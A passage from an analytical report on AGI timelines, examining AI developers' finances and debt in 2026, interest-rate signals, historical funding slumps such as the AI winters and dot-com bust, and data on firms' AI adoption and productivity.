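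### Company finances in late 2026

Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, writes that OpenAI's annualised revenue (its recent sales scaled up to a full year) was about $50 billion in September, some $20 billion less than previously reported. The higher figure counted sales through partners in full. Anthropic counts its partner sales in full, so the two companies' revenues are hard to compare.

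OpenAI's revenue grew by 50% between the second and third quarters, but at the end of November it was still about $50 billion, roughly 20% below the company's target. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that attributes this to the disappointing launch of GPT-6.2 and to customers who have not increased their spending.

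OpenAI also made an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the third quarter. At that rate it would lose $54 billion in a year, slightly more than its annualised revenue. Investors and lenders must therefore cover about half of its costs, except those that need no cash, such as pay in shares. According to the *Financial Times*, OpenAI was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round even after lowering its target. That sum would cover less than five months of losses. Investors became hesitant in the same autumn that OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, so better AI does not guarantee easier funding.

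Anthropic had no such trouble. In November it raised $81 billion in the largest stock-market flotation ever. Investors valued it at $1.5 trillion, or 23 times the $65 billion annualised revenue that Todd gives for September. Anthropic sold about 5% of itself and raised more than customers would pay it in a year at September's rate. If investors had valued it at ten times revenue, the same stake would have raised $35 billion. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of the group's recent findings, puts growth in Anthropic's compute spending at fourfold a year, faster than developers' revenue has typically grown.

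Nvidia's continued growth suggests that investors have so far favoured one developer over another without leaving the industry.

### Borrowing and the risk of a crash

A growing share of this money is debt. The Bank of England estimates that hyperscalers, the technology firms with the largest data centres, will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year (Dow Jones, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*, 2026). That is more than twice last year's amount, about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, and nearly a third of what the world spends on AI chips and data centres. The rest of that spending comes from profits, share sales, private loans and leases. Hyperscalers' total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments now exceed $4 trillion.

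AI-related bond sales cannot keep doubling every year for many more years. Three more doublings would take them to about $2.4 trillion a year, almost two-thirds of the current market for highly rated corporate bonds.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* of 26 November 2026 calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in a developer that spends the money on its chips. If the developer's sales then disappoint, the chipmaker loses both a customer and part of its investment. The Bank thinks such links make trouble in one market more likely to spread to others, and that companies could struggle to meet their commitments if investors came to expect less revenue from AI.

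Those expectations already swing widely. In a single week in November, companies on the Nasdaq stock exchange lost more than $4 trillion in market value, though prices partly recovered. The Bank found that the recent swings had done little damage to other markets and that the UK financial system had been resilient. It did not forecast a crash, but it is concerned that several weaknesses, including government debt and high interest rates, could cause trouble at the same time.

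AI investment may also be making further investment more expensive. The Bank suggests that the industry's demand for capital may be pushing up real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) reported in August that real borrowing costs in major economies had reached their highest level in more than a decade as AI companies and governments sold more bonds.

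### Kokotajlo's argument about 2030

Daniel Kokotajlo expects AGI soon, but he has also made a simple argument for how it could arrive late. In a debate, he estimated that the largest training run of 2020 cost $3–5 million and that costs had risen about 300-fold in the following five years. Another 300-fold increase would mean a $500 billion training run in 2030, which he thinks technology companies could not afford. If AI has not begun to transform the economy by then, he expects progress at least to taper off, and perhaps "a bit of an AI winter". AGI could then take a long time to arrive.

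His date may be slightly too early. A leading training run cost about $500 million at the start of 2026, according to the safety report. If the cost keeps rising about threefold a year, it will reach $500 billion around 2032.

The equipment for a training run costs much more than the run itself, because the run uses the chips for only part of their working lives. If chips and data centres last four years and the run takes three months, it uses up a sixteenth of their value. A $500 billion run would therefore need $8 trillion of equipment. The developer could use the equipment for other work afterwards, but somebody would have to pay for it up front.

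Kokotajlo makes a strong case that spending on training cannot keep tripling, but does not show how long this would delay AGI. Level spending would still buy more compute every year, and AGI might already be close when spending levels off. AGI would arrive after 2046 only if AI were still far from it in the early 2030s or the funding slump were deep and long. Past AI winters lasted for years, but developers then had no products earning tens of billions of dollars.

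### Why a crash might not cause a long delay

Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, some of the biggest spenders, do not depend on investors' enthusiasm. They earn large profits from advertising, software and online shopping, and could keep buying chips during a slump that bankrupted smaller developers. They could probably keep their spending level, but they could not triple it every year, and level spending would slow progress to a third of its pace.

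Governments might also fund AI development, especially if they came to see AGI as a military necessity. The US defence budget is around $1 trillion a year, about as much as the world spends on AI chips and data centres, so the United States could support a large project but would struggle to replace the whole industry's investment. Most governments are also short of money, and the Bank of England notes that rising public debt worldwide leaves them less able to respond to shocks. But a government could buy chips and data centres cheaply after a crash.

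Developers can also get more out of the chips they have. According to Epoch AI, the industry's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its computing power grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing power did about 1.8 times as much work. If that gain and the fall in chip prices continued, a fixed budget would buy about 2.6 times as much agent work each year as the year before. This would make AI more profitable, and agents could do more research. But some of these gains depend on engineers and experiments that a company in financial trouble might cut.

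Sam Altman has argued that falling prices will keep investment growing. He wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI drops about tenfold a year, and that people respond by using much more of it. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) tests this idea with a model of a developer that aims only to maximise profit. In the model, spending on training can grow exponentially if chips and training methods keep improving and data does not run out. But even under the most favourable assumptions, spending should grow more slowly than the current fivefold a year. If the model is right, developers are spending more than profit alone justifies.

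AI companies may want AGI more than they want profit. OpenAI and Google DeepMind set out to build it long before they had anything to sell, and their researchers would probably continue after a funding crash. They would also keep the algorithms they had already found. But they would have less compute, which would slow their progress. A crash might therefore delay AGI from 2030 to 2040, which would still be too early to count as a long timeline.

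### What investors' behaviour can reveal

High share prices are poor evidence that AGI is near. Investors might value Anthropic at $1.5 trillion because they expect AGI, or because they expect an excellent assistant for programmers and accountants. A crash would be equally poor evidence that AGI is far away, because competition can pass the benefits of better AI to customers rather than shareholders. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study that found chatbots were worth far more to users than companies earned from them.

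Share prices contain even less information about distant dates. An investor who wants a 10% annual return values a dollar of profit in 2046 at 15 cents today, so a share is worth about the same whether AGI comes in 2046 or ten years later.

A market in which people bet on the date would be more useful, but none extends far enough ahead. In *Basil Halperin*, an interview by Benzell and Fradkin, Halperin, an economist, complains that forecasting sites such as Metaculus have no money at stake. In the best real-money market he knows of, people can bet only on whether AI will pass a demanding version of the Turing test by 2030.

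In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed using long-term interest rates instead. People have less reason to save today if they expect AI either to make them much richer or to kill everyone, so borrowers should have to offer higher real interest rates to attract money. *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025) makes the same case for assets unrelated to AI, such as US government bonds.

A simple version of the standard formula shows the size of the effect:

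real interest rate = impatience + θ × growth rate + annual risk of extinction

Here θ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. With impatience at 1%, θ at 1, growth at 2% and no risk of extinction, the real interest rate is 3%. If growth rises to 11%, the rate rises to 12%. A 9% annual risk of extinction would have the same effect with growth still at 2%.

Suppose investors were certain that growth would stay at 2% for ten years and then run at 11% for the next 20. A 30-year bond would have to yield an average of 9% a year after inflation. If they gave this a 50% chance and were otherwise certain of ordinary growth, the yield would be about 4.8%. That is below 6%, the midpoint between 9% and the 3% yield under ordinary growth, because the bond is worth more if growth stays slow, when people need the money more.

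Real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low when Chow and colleagues were writing. From this, they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong about it.

Rates have since risen a great deal. The 30-year US government bond yielded 5.43% on 15 October 2026 (Yardeni, 2026, *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*). If investors expect inflation of 2.5%, the real yield is about 3%. Ordinary growth would produce a 3% rate in the simple formula, but a slightly different value for impatience or θ would change this interpretation.

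Analysts also disagree about why rates rose. Yasmin (2026) reports in *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise* that a strategist at JPMorgan Private Bank thinks investors may expect AI to raise productivity. The economist Robin Brooks (2026) blames government deficits in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*. He argues that if AI were responsible, yields should have fallen when AI shares did in early November, but he found almost no change. Yardeni reports that three weeks earlier the 30-year yield did fall during an AI scare, by a tenth of a percentage point, despite inflation figures that would normally have pushed it up. Neither episode settles the question, since each lasted only a few days. AI companies that borrow to build data centres can also push up interest rates, even if nobody expects AGI.

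The theory itself may also be wrong. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, objects that economic growth can mean entirely new goods as well as more of the same ones. Someone who expects to be able to buy a cure for ageing in 2045 has a good reason to save.

Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a finding by Caleb Maresca of New York University that rates on safe assets could fall to near zero even as AGI raised growth from 2% to 11%. In his model, the extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%. People who fear that AI will take their wages might, for example, pay a high price for safe assets. If Maresca is right, the low rates of 2023 were weak evidence for long timelines, and the higher rates of 2026 are weak evidence against them.

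## What earlier funding collapses and missed deadlines did to a technology

Funders have lost faith in promising technologies before, including AI. Governments cut funding for AI research in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s. Investors abandoned internet and telecoms companies between 2000 and 2002, and carmakers closed self-driving projects after 2020. Some of the work survived in each case. These histories help show how long a funding crash in the late 2020s might delay AGI.

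### The AI cuts of the 1970s

In the early 1970s, as applications for AI grants increased, Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician from outside the field, for an independent opinion, published as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, 1973). Lighthill judged that researchers had made respectable progress on automating particular tasks and on modelling the brain. He was much harsher about the work meant to connect the two, which aimed to build robots and programs with general abilities. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) likewise describes him as far more dismissive of "pure" AI research than of AI as a tool for other sciences.

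Respected scientists wrote to Lighthill in 1972 that an all-purpose intelligence that knew as much as a person was possible in the 1980s, and that machines might surpass human intelligence by 2000. At the time, the best chess programs played like good club amateurs, and speech recognition worked only with very small vocabularies. Machine translation had produced little of use despite enormous spending, and American funding for it had dried up after a critical review in 1966.

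Lighthill blamed much of this on the "combinatorial explosion", the rapid growth in the number of possibilities a program must consider as a problem gets bigger. If a game offers 30 moves at each turn, looking four turns ahead means examining 30⁴, or 810,000, sequences, and looking eight turns ahead means examining 656 billion. A computer 30 times as fast can look only one turn further, so faster machines alone would not make the general methods of the time work on large problems.

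He also described a version of the funding loop, in which continued failure would damage the prestige of general AI research and a loss of funding would follow. His own report helped bring this about, though the council may have wanted that result. Agar's *What is science for?* (2020) shows that the council steered the supposedly independent report from the start. Communications of the ACM's *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, a column on the history of computing, goes further and argues that the council commissioned it to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh, the leading British centre for AI. An overview published with Lighthill's report describes a massive loss of confidence that lasted almost a decade. British AI research continued, but no major new effort began until a meeting in 1982 led to AI funding under the government's Alvey programme.

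In the United States, most AI funding came from the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA. In 1969, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which restricted the department to research with a direct military use. Congress repealed it a year later, but the department kept the policy. According to Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002), DARPA's computing office spent about 60% of its money on basic research and 40% on applied research in the early 1970s. George Heilmeier, who ran DARPA from 1975 to 1977, roughly reversed those shares and kept the office's total budget flat.

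The AI slump of the 1970s was more a change of direction than a collapse. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) found that DARPA's AI funding for the three main university laboratories, at Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford, did not "even diminish much", although the agency demanded more reports and more tangible results. Robotics suffered more, especially at the Stanford Research Institute. Communications of the ACM cites the growth of the main American association for AI specialists, from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978, as evidence that there was no general winter. Joining an association costs far less than running a laboratory, so these figures are better evidence of interest than of funding. But they suggest that the memoirs of a few famous researchers have made the slump seem wider than it was.

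Speech recognition is a good test of whether the cuts delayed a technology. DARPA spent $3 million a year on it from 1971, aiming for a system that could understand 1,000 words. After five years one system, Harpy, came close to the goals and may have exceeded them, but the agency and researchers disagreed about the tests. DARPA ended the programme and did not fund speech research on a large scale again until 1984. Two of the programme's graduate students, James and Janet Baker, took their statistical method to IBM, where their program needed about an hour to decode one sentence. They founded Dragon Systems in 1982 and released a general-purpose product for continuous speech in 1997, when desktop computers had become fast enough. DARPA money during the eight-year gap would probably have improved the methods, but the product would still have had to wait for faster computers.

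### Expert systems, Lisp machines and the Fifth Generation

AI's next boom began with expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from interviews with human specialists. The computer maker DEC used one called XCON to turn customers' orders into manufacturing plans, and said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. New companies sold similar software, as well as expensive computers built to run Lisp, the programming language many AI researchers used.

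In 1981 the Japanese government announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year programme to build computers with human intelligence. DARPA responded in 1983 with Strategic Computing, committing $1 billion over ten years. DARPA promised the army a self-driving vehicle, the air force an automated assistant for pilots, and the navy a battle management system. The National Research Council reports that total federal funding for AI rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988. DARPA supplied 68% of the 1988 total.

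At a conference in 1984, Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case in which Strategic Computing collapsed, the Fifth Generation achieved nothing, every start-up failed and researchers hurriedly renamed their projects. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, concludes that events had matched his description by the end of the decade.

Expert systems disappointed buyers because they were narrow and costly to maintain. A small change in knowledge or practice could make a program obsolete, and a company that had automated its experts had to hire new ones to update the rules. By 1989 DEC employed 59 technical staff to do this. The Lisp machine makers failed because Sun Microsystems and others began selling cheaper general-purpose workstations. Japan's Fifth Generation project improved the country's computing infrastructure, but Roland and Shiman judge that the American lead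 in AI and software grew during those years.

Much of the cut at DARPA came from Jacob Schwartz, who took over the agency's computing office in 1987 and compared pursuing AI with existing methods to rowing to the moon. The office's AI and robotics budget fell from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989. Schwartz cut expert systems and ended the self-driving vehicle project, but he gave more money to speech recognition and to Carnegie Mellon's experimental vehicle, NavLab, and began funding work on neural networks. Private companies also cut back. *Comments on Martin Lam's article* quotes a July 1990 *Wall Street Journal* headline about "Slow Growth, Big Cutbacks" in the AI industry.

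Roland and Shiman conclude from Strategic Computing's missed deadlines that engineers can plan a complex project, such as the Apollo spacecraft, if all the parts exist or are within reach. Strategic Computing's timetable depended on parts that nobody had yet invented, such as general-purpose expert systems and reliable computer vision, and no amount of coordination could ensure that they were invented on time.

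The slump's length depends on the measure. Communications of the ACM calls it a "two-decade slump", partly because by 2010 the term "artificial intelligence" appeared in books less than a third as often as at its peak. But the number of AI-related patents issued each year in the United States rose from about 100 in 1985 to more than 900 in 1996, although looser patent rules explain some of the increase. Many researchers stopped using the name and worked on neural networks under labels such as "machine learning" and "pattern recognition", and companies put AI methods inside larger products. DARPA's logistics program DART was so useful in the 1991 Gulf War that some people thought it had repaid all the agency's AI spending during Strategic Computing.

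Growth returned in the 2010s with deep learning, which uses large neural networks. A leading 1983 textbook had dismissed random networks in two sentences because no attempt to make them learn had succeeded. *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM, argues that the loss of faith in older approaches made room for new ideas. If so, generous funding for expert systems in the 1990s might have kept talented people working on the wrong method for longer.

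### The dot-com and telecoms bust

The crash of 2000 hit companies with paying customers, whereas the AI slumps hit a field that depended on government grants. In the late 1990s, telecoms companies and their investors widely repeated a claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, when it was doubling roughly every year. Over three years, traffic would grow nearly 2,000-fold at the claimed rate and eightfold at the actual one. Companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable for demand that did not come in time, while better equipment let each fibre carry far more data. Estimates after the crash put the share of American long-distance fibre in use at around 5% or less.

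The Nasdaq index fell by 78% between March 2000 and October 2002 and did not regain its peak until 2015. American venture capital investment dropped from over $100 billion in 2000 to about $20 billion in 2003. WorldCom, one of the largest network operators, went bankrupt in July 2002 after an accounting fraud.

Internet use kept spreading through the dot-com crash, although the industry's revenue grew much more slowly afterward, as Erdil pointed out in his case for long timelines. US Census Bureau figures show online retail sales rising from about $28 billion in 2000 to about $45 billion in 2002, the worst years of the crash. Investors who had paid for the cables lost their money, but network capacity became very cheap. Later companies and their users got much of the benefit, through new services that needed a lot of capacity, such as online video.

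### Self-driving cars

DARPA dropped its self-driving vehicle in 1987, but Carnegie Mellon's work on NavLab continued and provided a foundation for later vehicles. DARPA revived public interest with robot races between 2004 and 2007, and Google started its own project, now Waymo, in 2009.

By the mid-2010s, companies were setting dates for driverless cars. Ford promised in 2016 to have cars without steering wheels in a ride service by 2021. General Motors planned to launch robotaxis in 2019. That year, Elon Musk predicted that more than a million Teslas would be able to work as robotaxis in 2020. Waymo opened a fully driverless service to the public in 2020, but only in part of the Phoenix area.

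Proving that a car is safe takes much longer than making it drive well on an ordinary day. When companies set these targets, about 1.1 people died for every 100 million miles driven on American roads. Suppose a driverless fleet has had no fatal crashes. To be 95% confident that its death rate is no higher than this, a company needs about three times the average distance between deaths:

3 ÷ (1.1 per 100 million miles) ≈ 270 million miles

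A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour day and night would take about 12 years to drive that far. Companies can also learn from smaller accidents and simulations, but rare events still make the last part of the work slow.

Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in October 2022, and Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. In San Francisco in October 2023, a robotaxi from GM's subsidiary Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another car had hit. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and in December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business after spending more than $10 billion on it.

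Waymo kept going because its parent company, Alphabet, could fund it from Google's advertising profits. It provided more than 250,000 paid rides a week by April 2025 and about 400,000 by early 2026, when it raised another $16 billion. If an average ride is five miles, 400,000 rides a week comes to about 100 million miles a year, or one in every 30,000 miles Americans drive. The first driverless service arrived close to the date companies had predicted, but robotaxis were still a tiny part of road transport years after the deadlines for mass use had passed.

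### Delay or change of direction

| Episode | What funders did | Length of the slump | What revived growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| British AI, 1973 | Research council lost confidence in general AI | Almost 10 years | Alvey programme |
| American AI, 1970s | DARPA moved money from basic to applied research | About 8 years | Strategic Computing |
| Expert systems, late 1980s | DARPA's computing office cut AI and robotics by a third in two years | About 20 years | Deep learning |
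| Dot-com and telecoms, 2000 | Venture capital fell by about 80% in three years | 3 years to the low point, 15 for share prices | Broadband and new online services |
| Self-driving cars, 2022 | Ford, Volkswagen and GM closed their projects | About 2 years | Waymo's driverless service |

In these cases, losing funding hurt particular companies and methods more than the technology itself. Speech recognition work moved from DARPA's contractors to IBM and Dragon, and Waymo outlasted Cruise in self-driving cars. The longest slump, which followed the failure of expert systems, ended when neural networks replaced hand-written rules.

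That slump is also the hardest to attribute to a lack of funding. Roland and Shiman report that computers at the end of the 1970s performed about 2 × 10⁷ operations a second and cite an estimate of 10¹⁸ for the human brain. If computers doubled in speed every year, closing that gap would take about 36 years. With Erdil's estimate of 10¹⁵, it would take about 26. Researchers might have discovered deep learning's methods sooner with more grants, but for most of the slump they would have lacked the computers to use them well.

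Even so, losing funding can delay a technology that is ready. GM's withdrawal removed one of Waymo's few serious competitors just as driverless services had begun to work. A similar retreat from AI in 2029 would do more damage than the cuts of 1987 if the remaining work mainly needed a lot of computing power, and less damage if it needed a new idea.

### What AI in 2026 has in common with earlier booms

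The telecoms boom is the closest match to AI in how it was financed. Telecoms companies borrowed to build capacity before customers needed it, and AI companies and their suppliers are now borrowing heavily for data centres. Equipment makers such as Lucent also lent customers money to buy their equipment, much as some chipmakers now invest in AI developers. When those customers failed, Lucent lost both their business and the money it had lent them.

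AI also still depends on a small number of funders. In 1988, one DARPA decision affected two-thirds of federal AI money. Today a handful of technology companies buy most of the advanced chips. These companies earn their profits separately, and Chinese companies and governments are also spending, so no single official could cut the field's funding by a third. But the companies watch the same markets and AI results, and could all become cautious in the same year.

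Revenue is the clearest difference. A review cited by the National Research Council put the North American market for expert systems in the late 1990s at about $250 million, roughly 70% of the commercial AI market. OpenAI and Anthropic now earn about 300 times as much as that whole market, before adjusting for inflation. Their customers would still want AI after a crash, as shoppers still wanted the internet in 2002. But WorldCom went bankrupt despite billions of dollars in revenue, and investors may refuse to fund a technology's next expansion even when customers keep using it.

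Current AI also benefits more from extra computing power than the programs Lighthill studied did. The combinatorial explosion cancelled most of the gains those programs got from faster machines, whereas larger training runs have kept producing more capable models. Cheaper chips would therefore still help during a slump.

An AI crash would leave less behind, however. Companies could leave a fibre-optic cable unused for ten years and then connect it, but AI chips lose most of their value within a few years because newer ones do the same work with less electricity. The buildings and power connections would last much longer, and a developer that bought them cheaply after a crash could fill them with new chips.

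A slump would have to be unusually long to delay AGI past 2046 by itself. One that began in 2029 and lasted ten years, like Britain's, would end in 2039, and some progress would continue in the meantime. One that lasted twenty years, like the slump after expert systems, would end in 2049. That slump lasted so long because the main method had stopped working and computers were too slow for its replacement. A financial crash alone looks more like the dot-com bust, in which the technology kept improving and spreading.

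### How much the past can reveal

These are only a few cases, and people remember them partly because the technologies recovered. People call a period of low funding a "winter" only if funding later returns. By contrast, no airline has offered supersonic passenger flights since Concorde carried its last passengers in 2003. A fair sample would include technologies like this, and its average slump would be longer. The cases are also not independent, since the two AI slumps involved many of the same people and the same agency.

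Long-run trends are also an unreliable guide. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that disputes about whether AGI will transform society depend more on people's beliefs about the history of technology than on technical facts. Its example is Henry Adams, an American historian who noticed in 1904 that coal production kept doubling and concluded that technological progress in general was accelerating. He later predicted that the rate of progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

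The inventor Ray Kurzweil makes a more careful version of the argument, accepting that any single technology eventually levels off but expecting a new one to take over each time, so that overall progress keeps accelerating. The history of AI only partly fits this view. Deep learning did replace expert systems after they levelled off, but about 24 years passed between DARPA's cuts in the late 1980s and deep learning's breakthrough in image recognition in 2012. If today's methods levelled off in 2030 and the next ones took as long to arrive, AGI would not arrive before the 2050s, unless AI systems could by then help to find those methods much sooner.

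## What adoption data and workplace trials show about AI short of AGI

If AGI arrives late, there would be about two decades in which AI helps most professionals but cannot replace them. Such AI could still make a country much richer, but only if firms learn to use it well. Firms often took far longer to learn to use earlier technologies than inventors took to create them.

### AI as normal technology

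In April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published a well-known account of this kind of future, *AI as Normal Technology*, with the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and reject treating it as a separate species that might become superintelligent. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

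In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, Narayanan divides a technology's progress into stages. Invention produces new methods and abilities, such as large language models. Innovation turns them into products, such as a code editor with built-in AI. In early adoption, individuals try the products, for example by making simple apps for themselves. In adaptation, people and organisations change how they work.

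The stages move at different speeds because different things hold them back. A laboratory with enough chips can improve a model in months. A product takes longer because it has to be reliable and work with the customer's software and records. One person can start using a chatbot in an afternoon, but adaptation needs many people to agree. A hospital might take weeks to buy an AI that drafts discharge letters, a year to connect it to patient records, and several more years to decide who checks the letters and how many doctors each ward now needs.

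Faster invention therefore does little to speed up the whole process. If the four stages took one, two, three and 15 years in turn, making invention instant would cut the total from 21 years to 20. The actual time saved would be greater, because the stages overlap and better models also make products easier to build.

Narayanan and Kapoor have kept to this view through a year of rapid progress. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July talk to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) said the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, for example from AI that improves itself. Even then, he doesn't expect any laboratory milestone to put everyone suddenly out of work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative but expect human and organisational change to limit its effects more than AI's abilities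 do.

### How factories took up electricity

The standard precedent comes from the economic historian Paul David, who asked in his 1990 article "The Dynamo and the Computer" why computers had done so little for productivity. In steam-powered factories, one large engine drove the machines using shafts and belts that ran through the building. Owners built upwards to keep machines close to the engine, and placed them where the shafts could reach. The whole system had to turn even when only one machine was needed.

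At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel, but production went on much as before. The bigger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Factories could then spread over a single floor, owners could arrange machines in the order of production, and workers could stop one machine without stopping the rest.

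Power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. They took about two more decades to reach half. Manufacturing productivity growth jumped in the 1920s, and David linked roughly half of the increase to the spread of motors. In testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, Rinehart (2026) used the same history to argue that electrification helped only manufacturers who were willing to redesign their factories.

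Part of the delay made business sense, because an owner with a working steam-powered factory had little reason to demolish it until it wore out. Firms can change software more cheaply than buildings, so AI may need less time. But an office that gives everyone a chatbot without changing their jobs is similar to a factory that replaced its engine and kept the belts.

### The productivity J-curve

Reorganising also takes work that official statistics mostly leave out. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson called the result a "productivity J-curve", in which measured productivity falls before it rises.

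A hypothetical firm has 100 employees, who each produce $100,000 of goods a year. Ten of them spend a year redesigning how the firm works, so it sells $9 million of goods instead of $10 million. Measured productivity falls by 10%, because statisticians still count all 100 employees but do not count the new methods as output, although the firm has in effect invested $1 million in them. If the new methods let every employee produce 15% more than before, sales rise to $11.5 million the next year. Measured productivity then rises by 28%, which overstates the improvement because the previous year's figure was too low.

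The economist Jason Furman, a former adviser to President Obama, sees firms at every point on this curve. In July, according to a report by the Chinese business outlet Yicai (冯, 2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*), he said some firms had become less productive because they had hired people to explore AI but had not yet learned to use it. He said most had not really started, and perhaps 10% had worked out how to use it and were gaining a lot.

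Economists disagree about whether AI has begun to raise productivity across the economy. In February, Ma (2026) reported in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* that Brynjolfsson believed the "harvest phase" had begun after US productivity growth doubled in 2025. In March, in the running review *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, the economist Alex Imas also saw signs of AI's effect in newly revised figures. But *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a review by Federal Reserve staff (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), attributes the recent rise mostly to causes that predate generative AI. Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD told Yicai that productivity growth had slowed again in 2026.

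The J-curve makes this dispute hard to settle, because its supporters can interpret weak productivity as a sign of investment and strong productivity as its result. To test the idea, economists would need to measure how many hours firms spend on reorganisation and then check whether those firms do better later.

### How many firms and workers use AI

Estimates of AI use vary widely, mostly because surveys ask different people about different things. The US Census Bureau surveys about 200,000 businesses every two weeks and asks whether they have recently used AI. According to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026), the share that said yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. Until November 2025, the bureau asked only about using AI to produce goods and services. When it began asking about using AI in any business function, the share jumped to 17.3%.

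Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* follows the new series to November 2026, and Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026) breaks it down by firm size. Willison also explains that an executive order in October made the bureau replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the question. The share fell by less than half a point in the next survey and then recovered.

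Two other measures of AI adoption by firms are higher. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) uses payment records from Ramp, a business spending company. These records miss free tools and AI built into other software, but Ramp's customers may be unusually keen on new technology. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. For workers, the best source is Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which draws on nine national surveys with more than 40,000 respondents in all.

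| Source | Date | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau series in Kent Applied | 1 November 2026 | US firms using AI | 25.0% |
| Willison | October 2026 | US firms with 250 or more staff using AI | 40.7% |
| St. Louis Fed | September 2026 | Firms in Ramp's records paying for AI | More than half |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Published February 2026 | Firms in four countries using AI | 69% |
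| Harvard University | August 2026 | US workers using AI for work | 40.5% |
| Harvard University | August 2026 | US work hours spent using AI | 5.3% |
| Harvard University | August 2026 | US work hours saved by AI | 2.1% |

Adoption has run slightly ahead of firms' own plans. In the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 20–23% of firms surveyed from December 2025 to May 2026 expected to be using AI within six months. By November, 25% were using it.

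Most of this use is light. The executives in the four-country survey used AI for an average of only an hour and a half a week. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) found that more than 80% of occupations have at least a fifth of their workers using AI, but only 40% have at least half. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), whose working paper is the source of these figures, note that people who do very similar work differ widely in whether they use AI. So something besides the technology, such as training, habit or an employer's rules, must be keeping many of them from using it.

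### What AI has done to output and prices

So far AI has affected the American economy mainly through the money companies spend on building it. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) puts this spending into the Federal Reserve's model of the economy. By the third quarter of 2026, companies were spending 1.3% of GDP more on data centres and their equipment than the earlier trend implied. But Furman assumed that about three-quarters of this extra spending goes to imports, which do not add to GDP. The remaining quarter comes to about 0.3% of GDP, which is also the model's estimate of how much the buildout has raised output.

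The rise in share prices that came with the AI buildout has made households richer and more willing to spend. Furman estimates that the buildout and this extra spending have together raised GDP by about 0.6% and cut unemployment by 0.3 percentage points. His estimate excludes productivity gains, and he calls the signs of them "debatable and not large".

In the same model, an end to the boom would take about half a percentage point off growth in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second. Furman questions whether the damage would be so mild. If it were, a funding crash could set AI developers back by years with little effect on most of the economy.

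The buildout has also raised prices. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's research blog, reports that the leading AI firms committed about $300 billion to investment in 2025, and that demand from AI is making consumer electronics more expensive. Carollo and colleagues find these effects large enough to raise overall inflation, so people who never use AI are also paying higher prices.

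Nine in ten executives in the four-country survey reported that AI had had no effect on their firms' employment or productivity over the past three years. For the next three, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% on average and cut employment by 0.7%. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, surveyed American executives and found that measured productivity gains were smaller than executives believed. The gains seemed to come mainly from new products and extra demand, and less from lower costs.

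The Census Bureau asked firms whether AI had changed their total employment in the past six months. Between November 2025 and February 2026, 2.3% said AI had increased it, 2.0% said AI had decreased it, and 95.7% reported no change. Most of the firms reporting no change weren't using AI, since only about 18% of all firms were at the time. If all the firms that reported a change were AI users, they made up nearly a quarter of users. That is an upper limit, because some of the answers look unreliable. Two years earlier, 5.4% of firms reported a change when only about 5% used AI.

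### Entry-level jobs

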